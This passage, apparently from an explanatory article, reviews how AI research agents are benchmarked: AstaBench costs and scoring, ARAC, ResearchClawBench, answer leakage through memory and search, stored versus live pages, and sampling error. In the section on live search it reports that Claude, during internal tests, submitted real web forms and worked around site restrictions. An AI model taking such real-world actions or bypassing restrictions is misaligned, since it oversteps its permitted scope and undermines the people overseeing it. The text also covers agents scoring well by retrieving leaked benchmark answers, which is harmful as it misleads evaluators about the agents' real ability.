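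AstaBench reports costs because an agent can often raise its score by spending more, for example by repeating a task and taking a majority vote. The software converts each run's model use into dollars with a fixed price list, so later price changes don't affect comparisons. A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per problem. In the ReAct loop, Gemini 2.5 Flash cost $0.71 per problem and scored 15.3%, while o3, which was more expensive per token, cost $0.16 and scored 39.4%. Bragg and colleagues explain that weaker models often take more steps or get stuck in loops.

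These scores are from 2025, and agents have since become much better at at least one part of the suite. The best AstaBench score on CORE-Bench-Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, was 56.8%. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard now lists the original benchmark as solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 was run in a harness based on Claude Code and evaluators corrected some grading errors by hand.

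### Scoring a search when nobody knows how many papers exist

AstaBench's paper-finding test has 333 queries of three kinds. Navigational queries identify one known paper by a short description, such as "the alpha-geometry paper". Metadata queries set conditions on facts such as venue, date or citations. Semantic queries, of which there are 242, describe the content of the papers sought.

The first two kinds have complete gold sets and are scored by F1. For semantic queries, a model judge checks each returned paper against a list of criteria, which gives precision but not recall. Bragg and colleagues therefore estimate the number of relevant papers. They run several versions of Ai2's own search agent with a lenient threshold, combine the results, and multiply the total by a factor between 2 and 10 to allow for papers the agent missed. The score is the harmonic mean of nDCG and recall against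 this estimate.

Suppose the combined runs find 15 papers and the factor is 4, so the estimate is 60 relevant papers. If only 20 exist, an agent that finds all of them gets an estimated recall of 0.33. The scores are useful for comparing agents, but an agent with a low score may still have found most of the literature.

Ai2's Paper Finder scored 39.7% at about $0.06 per query, and GPT-5 with ReAct scored 26.4% at $0.43. Paper Finder was at a disadvantage because many of the queries were ones that had been difficult for it. Its lead depends on how clearly the instructions explain the scoring. In the original announcement, Ai2's *AstaBench* (2025), Paper Finder scored more than twice as much as its closest rival, but the general agents improved after a later update made the instructions better reflect the scoring criteria.

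### Steps completed and projects completed

E2E-Bench, the part of AstaBench that tests whole projects, gives the agent a research question about AI and a detailed description of how to investigate it. One question is whether prompts that work well for large language models also help smaller ones. The agent must write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and submit a report with the code and data. Since the description specifies most of the plan, the test provides little evidence of whether the agent could have designed the study. A second version, E2E-Bench-Hard, has less simplified tasks.

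A model judge checks the report, code and data against a list of required steps, typically 10 to 15 per project. The table shows the average share of steps completed and the share of projects in which the agent completed every step.

| Agent | Steps | Whole projects | Steps, hard version | Whole projects, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asta Panda | 70.5% | 0% | 68.2% | 3% |
| Asta CodeScientist | 65.3% | 5% | 64.5% | 3% |
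| Faker | 39.2% | 0% | 25.4% | 0% |

Each version has 40 test projects, so 5% is two projects and 3% is one. Bragg and colleagues attribute the low rates to failures compounding over the steps (if an agent has a 70% chance of passing each of ten steps independently, its chance of passing all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%). The results fit this calculation, but one or two successes are too few to show that the failures are independent. A single requirement that nearly every agent fails would also produce low rates. In ARE-bench, agents completed whole tasks much more often than independent failures would imply.

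Judging by its name, Faker, a baseline that cost about three cents per project, presumably makes up its results. If so, a judge gave invented work credit for 39% of the steps, more than the 30% for GPT-5 in a ReAct loop. Requiring agents to submit code and data evidently doesn't eliminate all credit for plausible writing. Counting only completed projects does eliminate it here, but leaves almost nothing for comparing the other agents.

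The hard version also separates agents that score similarly on the easier one. On the easier version, Smolagents Coder, a general-purpose agent, completed 62.8% of the steps with GPT-5 for about $0.21 per project, not far behind Asta Panda, which cost $10.64. On the hard version, Smolagents Coder completed only 30.3%, while Asta Panda stayed close to 70%.

### ARAC and the effect of a fresh start at each stage

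To find out which stage is weakest, evaluators can give an agent correct material at the start of each one. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *ARAC*, did this with 200 papers accepted at ICLR 2026. They tested 11 systems for automated research, all running the same model, Kimi-K2.6, so that differences would come from the harness. Each system completes three separate stages, worth 100 points in total:

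- Proposal (40 points). The system gets background on the field and a vague hint about the paper's idea. It has to find related work, propose a method and choose suitable test data.
- Experiment (35 points). It gets the published method and has to implement it in code with sensible settings.
- Synthesis (25 points). It gets the published results and has to explain them.

Much of the grading uses criteria that Cui and colleagues drew from 7,000 conference papers and the reviewers' discussions of them. The table shows the share of available points that four of the systems earned.

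| System | Proposal | Experiment | Synthesis | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | 60% | 76% | 70% | 67.9 |
| ARIS | 58% | 71% | 68% | 64.9 |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 52% | 61% | 77% | 61.7 |
| Claude Code | 38% | 76% | 51% | 54.5 |

In tests by Cui and colleagues, all 11 systems earned a smaller share of the available points for proposals than for any other stage, although the researchers conclude that experiments are the main bottleneck. The stages may differ in how strictly they are graded, so proposing a study may not be harder for these systems than implementing one. Claude Code, a coding agent tested without any research framework, earned the most points for code but the fewest for its proposals and analyses. Adding a package of research instructions raised its total from 54.5 to 61.2 but did not improve its code.

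Removing the hint also lowered the average score for the proposed method from 14.0 to 11.1 out of 25.

Ten doctoral candidates ranked ten of the systems, and their rankings correlated with ARAC's at 0.88 for proposals, 0.90 for synthesis and 0.66 for experiments. The candidates put AI Scientist first on experiments, while ARAC put it fifth. Cui and colleagues suggest that the candidates also considered experimental design and resource use, which ARAC leaves out at that stage. Agreement on the order supports comparisons between systems, but it doesn't justify interpreting a score of 67.9 on its own, for example as two thirds of a human researcher's ability.

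In ARAC, a system's mistakes at one stage don't carry over to the next. A flawed proposal doesn't affect the code, because the coding stage starts from the published method, and faulty code doesn't affect the analysis, because the results come from the paper. So although its title includes the phrase "end-to-end", ARAC doesn't measure how often a system would complete a whole project.

### ResearchClawBench and the published paper as a benchmark

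*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tests the stages together. Its 40 tasks come from published papers in ten fields, including astronomy, chemistry, energy and neuroscience. The agent gets a research question, related literature and the raw data, but not the paper itself. It must choose and run an analysis, produce figures and write a report.

One task concerns hypothetical low-mass particles that would slow down spinning black holes. A black hole that still spins fast is therefore evidence against particles of certain masses. The agent gets thousands of estimates of the mass and spin of two black holes and must work out which particles these estimates rule out. Experts wrote a weighted rubric from the published paper. Summarising the data correctly is worth 20%, and calculating the range of excluded masses is worth 30%. The rest includes limits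 on how strongly the particles interact with one another.

A score of 50 means the work is as good as the published paper, and a higher score means it goes further. Claude Code had the highest average of seven research agents, at 21.5. Of the seventeen language models run in a simple ReAct harness, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, at 20.7. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21.1 on the benchmark's leaderboard of 9 June 2026.

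Different models did well on different tasks, but taking the best of the 17 models' results on each task still gives an average of only 26.5, little more than half of what the published papers would get. That figure is probably too high, because choosing the best result by the judge's score also favors results that the judge overrated.

Agents most often failed by using a different experimental procedure from the paper's, presenting evidence that didn't match, or leaving out the scientific core of the work. Leaving out the core is clearly a fault, but a different procedure might be a legitimate alternative. *ResearchClawBench* aims to treat the published paper as a reference study instead of the only correct answer. However, experts derived the rubrics from that paper's results, so an agent that used another sound procedure could still lose points. A specialist would have to check the agent's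 procedure on its own merits to tell those cases from real errors.

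## Leaked answers, search tools and the uncertainty of scores

ResearchClawBench doesn't give the agent the published paper, because the paper contains the answer. Many research benchmarks take their answers from published work, and an agent may get hold of such an answer in three ways:

- The model may remember the source paper, or facts from it, from its training.
- A search may return the paper or survey from which the builders took the answer.
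- A search may return the benchmark itself, because researchers often post their questions and answers online.

In each case, the agent can score well without doing the work the task calls for.

### Answers from memory

Researchers can estimate the effect of memory by taking away the search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this for BrowseComp. With no tools and four attempts per question, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once, compared with 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Search added 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek, leaving their totals about three points apart. A correct answer from memory doesn't prove that a model saw the benchmark in training, since it may have learned the facts elsewhere.

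*LiveBrowseComp* also introduces 335 questions that each depend on a fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were roughly 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the ranking of the models changed. People needed about the same effort for both sets, so scores may have dropped because the models could not rely on remembered answers. This protection against remembered answers is temporary because later models will train on the same facts.

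Another common check compares a model's scores on material from before and after its training data ended, because a drop might mean that the model remembered the older material. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that the pattern depends heavily on how the questions are written. Questions generated by a language model gave a very different pattern over time from fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from the same material.

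### Source surveys in TaxoBench

In TaxoBench, an agent that finds the source survey could copy its references. Zhang and colleagues report that agents retrieved the survey in 119 of 504 runs. The 119 are probably retrievals rather than runs, since 77 of them are for Qwen, which made only 72 runs.

They reply that these retrievals don't affect recall. No survey is in its own gold set, and removing the 119 entries leaves every recall figure unchanged. However, this doesn't show whether the agents copied the surveys' references. Copied references would count as correct papers and stay in the score after the survey is removed. The audit also covered only the papers that agents listed, so it would miss an agent that read a survey without listing it.

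Qwen made most of the retrievals but had a recall of only 4.35%, which suggests that it copied little. OpenAI's o3 system had the best recall but made only four retrievals. Rerunning the agents with the source surveys blocked would test for copying more directly.

### Finding the benchmark's own answers

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose searches return a test question together with its answer. They report that on three question sets, including GPQA, agents found the answers to about 3% of questions on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Accuracy on those questions fell when the researchers blocked the site.

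In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also looked for leaks on forums, exam sites and other pages. They used six sets of medical questions and mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose full trajectories they could read. The agent found a page with both the question and the answer for 0.9% to 24% of questions, depending on the set. The highest share was for MedMCQA, an older set based on Indian medical entrance exams.

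They conclude that leakage can raise scores by up to 4%. The figure seems to come from the agent's scores on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge. The agent scored 24.83% on all 149 and 20.78% on the 77 with no sign of leakage. But the agent found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, and those three could add at most two percentage points. The questions with and without signs of leakage may also differ in difficulty. On MedMCQA, the same comparison would suggest that leakage lowered the score.

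Frequent leakage doesn't always raise scores much. For 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set, Gemini Deep Research visited pages that contained both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could already answer nearly all of them.

A search tool for scientific papers can reduce one kind of leakage and increase another. Valyu, a research product that seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Benchmarks that take their questions from papers and let agents search the same literature have a similar problem.

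### What date limits and blocked pages prevent

A date limit on a corpus, such as the one in *Inspire*, keeps the source paper and everything published after it out of the search results if the dates are correct, but it can't remove what the model learned in training. The limit also has to apply to the search itself. TaxoBench applies its cut-off only to the gold set, so agents can still find the survey and later pages about it.

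Evaluators can block only the addresses they know about. Wang and colleagues point out that checking for visits to dataset sites misses copies hosted elsewhere, and that a visit doesn't prove the agent saw an answer. *Glasseek* (2026) therefore uses two steps. Software first flags searches and page requests that mention a benchmark or a site that hosts one, and a model judge then checks whether the returned text closely matches the question. The leaks the paper describes include records of earlier agents' solutions.

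A closed collection can leak answers too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) warns that the search index may contain them. Keeping the test questions private prevents agents from finding them online, but also makes the answer key harder for outsiders to check.

### Live search and stored pages

Live search is realistic because the agent has to deal with recent, misleading and unavailable pages, as a user would. But the results change from day to day, so nobody can repeat a test exactly. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) adds that commercial search services do not disclose how they retrieve pages, and offers a fixed environment as an alternative.

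An agent with live access can also act on real websites. Anthropic announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that it had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

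A frozen corpus avoids these problems but leaves out some of what an agent might look for. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by testing agents on 89 web research tasks, both with live search and with stored pages. It comes from FutureSearch, a company that does AI-based research for clients, and is different from DeepResearch Bench, which compares reports with a reference report. The tasks include finding a reliable figure, checking a claim and compiling a dataset. Each task has thousands of stored pages, with a median of about 10,000 for checking a claim and 111,000 for gathering evidence.

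The stored version, RetroSearch, handles a query in four steps:

1. It sends the query to a live Google search service.
2. It removes any result for which it has no stored copy.
3. A language model writes a new preview of each remaining page from the stored text.
4. The agent receives the list in the same format as ordinary search results.

The pages are frozen, but their order still depends on Google's current ranking. Two runs a year apart could therefore return different lists.

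The table shows the average scores of six of the eleven models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Live search | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Nine of the eleven models scored lower with stored pages than with live search, perhaps because some useful pages were missing. The two rankings are similar, with a correlation of about 0.92, so stored pages are good enough to separate strong models from weak ones. They are less reliable for comparing models with similar scores. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was fourth with live search but tied for first with stored pages.

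Missing pages can also make a task easier. Bosse and colleagues note that builders can predict which pages lead to the right answer more easily than they can predict all the pages that might mislead an agent.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A score reflects the combination of model, harness, search tool and budget. In FutureSearch's tests, ChatGPT with o3 and web search did better than both OpenAI's Deep Research, which also ran on o3, and FutureSearch's own o3 agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, Chen and colleagues raised GPT-5's accuracy to 70.1% by giving it a better retriever, which also reduced the number of searches it needed. In AutoResearchBench, switching from academic search to open web search lowered the average scores.

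To compare models, evaluators should use the same tasks, corpus, search tool, instructions and judge, and set the same limit on tool calls, tokens or money. They also need to record what each model actually used, because the same settings don't guarantee the same budget. In TaxoBench, Grok-4 used an average of 924 tokens at the "high" reasoning setting, while Qwen3.8-Max used 12,797. In an earlier test, Gemini 3 Pro gave identical outputs with reasoning set to on and off, because the service ignored the setting.

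Researchers can't always test models in an identical harness. Bosse and colleagues dropped the written thought from the ReAct loop for reasoning models, which often rejected requests to produce one. Someone choosing a product may learn more from a comparison of complete systems, each in its own harness and with its cost listed, but that comparison can't show whether the models themselves account for the difference in results.

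### Sampling error

Even a fair comparison covers only a sample of the tasks that a benchmark could have included. If an agent passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√[p × (1 − p) ÷ n].

A score's standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score the agent would get over all similar tasks. It is about 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6's 9.39% on AutoResearchBench's 600 identification questions, and about 5.5 points for GPT-6.1-Sol's 66% on the 75 tasks in ARE-bench. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 7% to 12% for the first score and from about 55% to 77% for the second.

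If the errors in two scores are independent, the standard error of the difference between the scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table applies this formula to four comparisons, treating each ARE-bench score as if it came from one attempt per task.

| Benchmark | Models compared | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchBench | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 1.95 | 1.6 |
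| AutoResearchBench | Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.18 | 1.4 |
| ARE-bench | GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.3 | 7.9 |
| ARE-bench | GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Differences of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. The scores are therefore too close to rank Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on AutoResearchBench, or the top two models on ARE-bench, though both leaders are clearly ahead of the DeepSeek models. The gap between o3 (0.51) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.49) on FutureSearch's 89 tasks is also too small to rank them, and Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that having so few tasks, with two runs each, makes rigorous statistics difficult.

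These standard errors account only for random variation. A leaked answer or an incomplete gold set can bias a score, and adding more tasks with the same fault won't remove the bias.

### Why repeated runs are not enough

The three attempts per task in ARE-bench make its scores more precise than the table assumes. But repeated runs reduce only the luck within each task. They can't show how the agent would do on other tasks. With k runs per task, the squared standard error is

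(B + W ÷ k) ÷ n,

where B measures how much the agent's chance of success varies between tasks, and W measures how much its results vary between runs of the same task. Together they add up to p × (1 − p). If B and W are equal, three runs lower GPT-6.1-Sol's standard error from 5.5 points to about 4.5, and no number of further runs could bring it below 3.9. Only more tasks would do that.

### Comparing models task by task

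A paired comparison can give a clearer result from the same tasks. It looks at the difference between two models on each task, so a task that is hard for both doesn't affect the result. For tasks scored as pass or fail, only those that one model passes and the other fails count towards the difference. If b is the number that only model A passes and c the number that only model B passes, the difference is (b − c) ÷ n and its standard error is

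√[b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n] ÷ n.

If agent A passes 50 of 75 tasks and agent B passes 43, A leads by 9.3 percentage points. The standard error of that lead depends on how many tasks both agents pass.

| Overlap | Only A passes | Only B passes | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| They pass mostly the same tasks | 8 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Their successes are nearly unrelated | 21 | 14 | 7.8 |

In the first case, the lead is 2.4 standard errors and probably real. In the second, it is 1.2, and pairing has barely reduced the standard error. The two models' average scores are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell which case applies without published results for each task.

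A paired comparison can still be inconclusive. When Zhang and colleagues compared human and model taxonomies on the same ten surveys, the human taxonomies clearly outscored Kimi-K3's on depth-matched Sem-Path. On ARI, they led by an average of 5.63 points, but the 95% interval ran from −1.77 to 12.79, so ten surveys were too few to show whether the humans or Kimi-K3 grouped the papers more like the expert.
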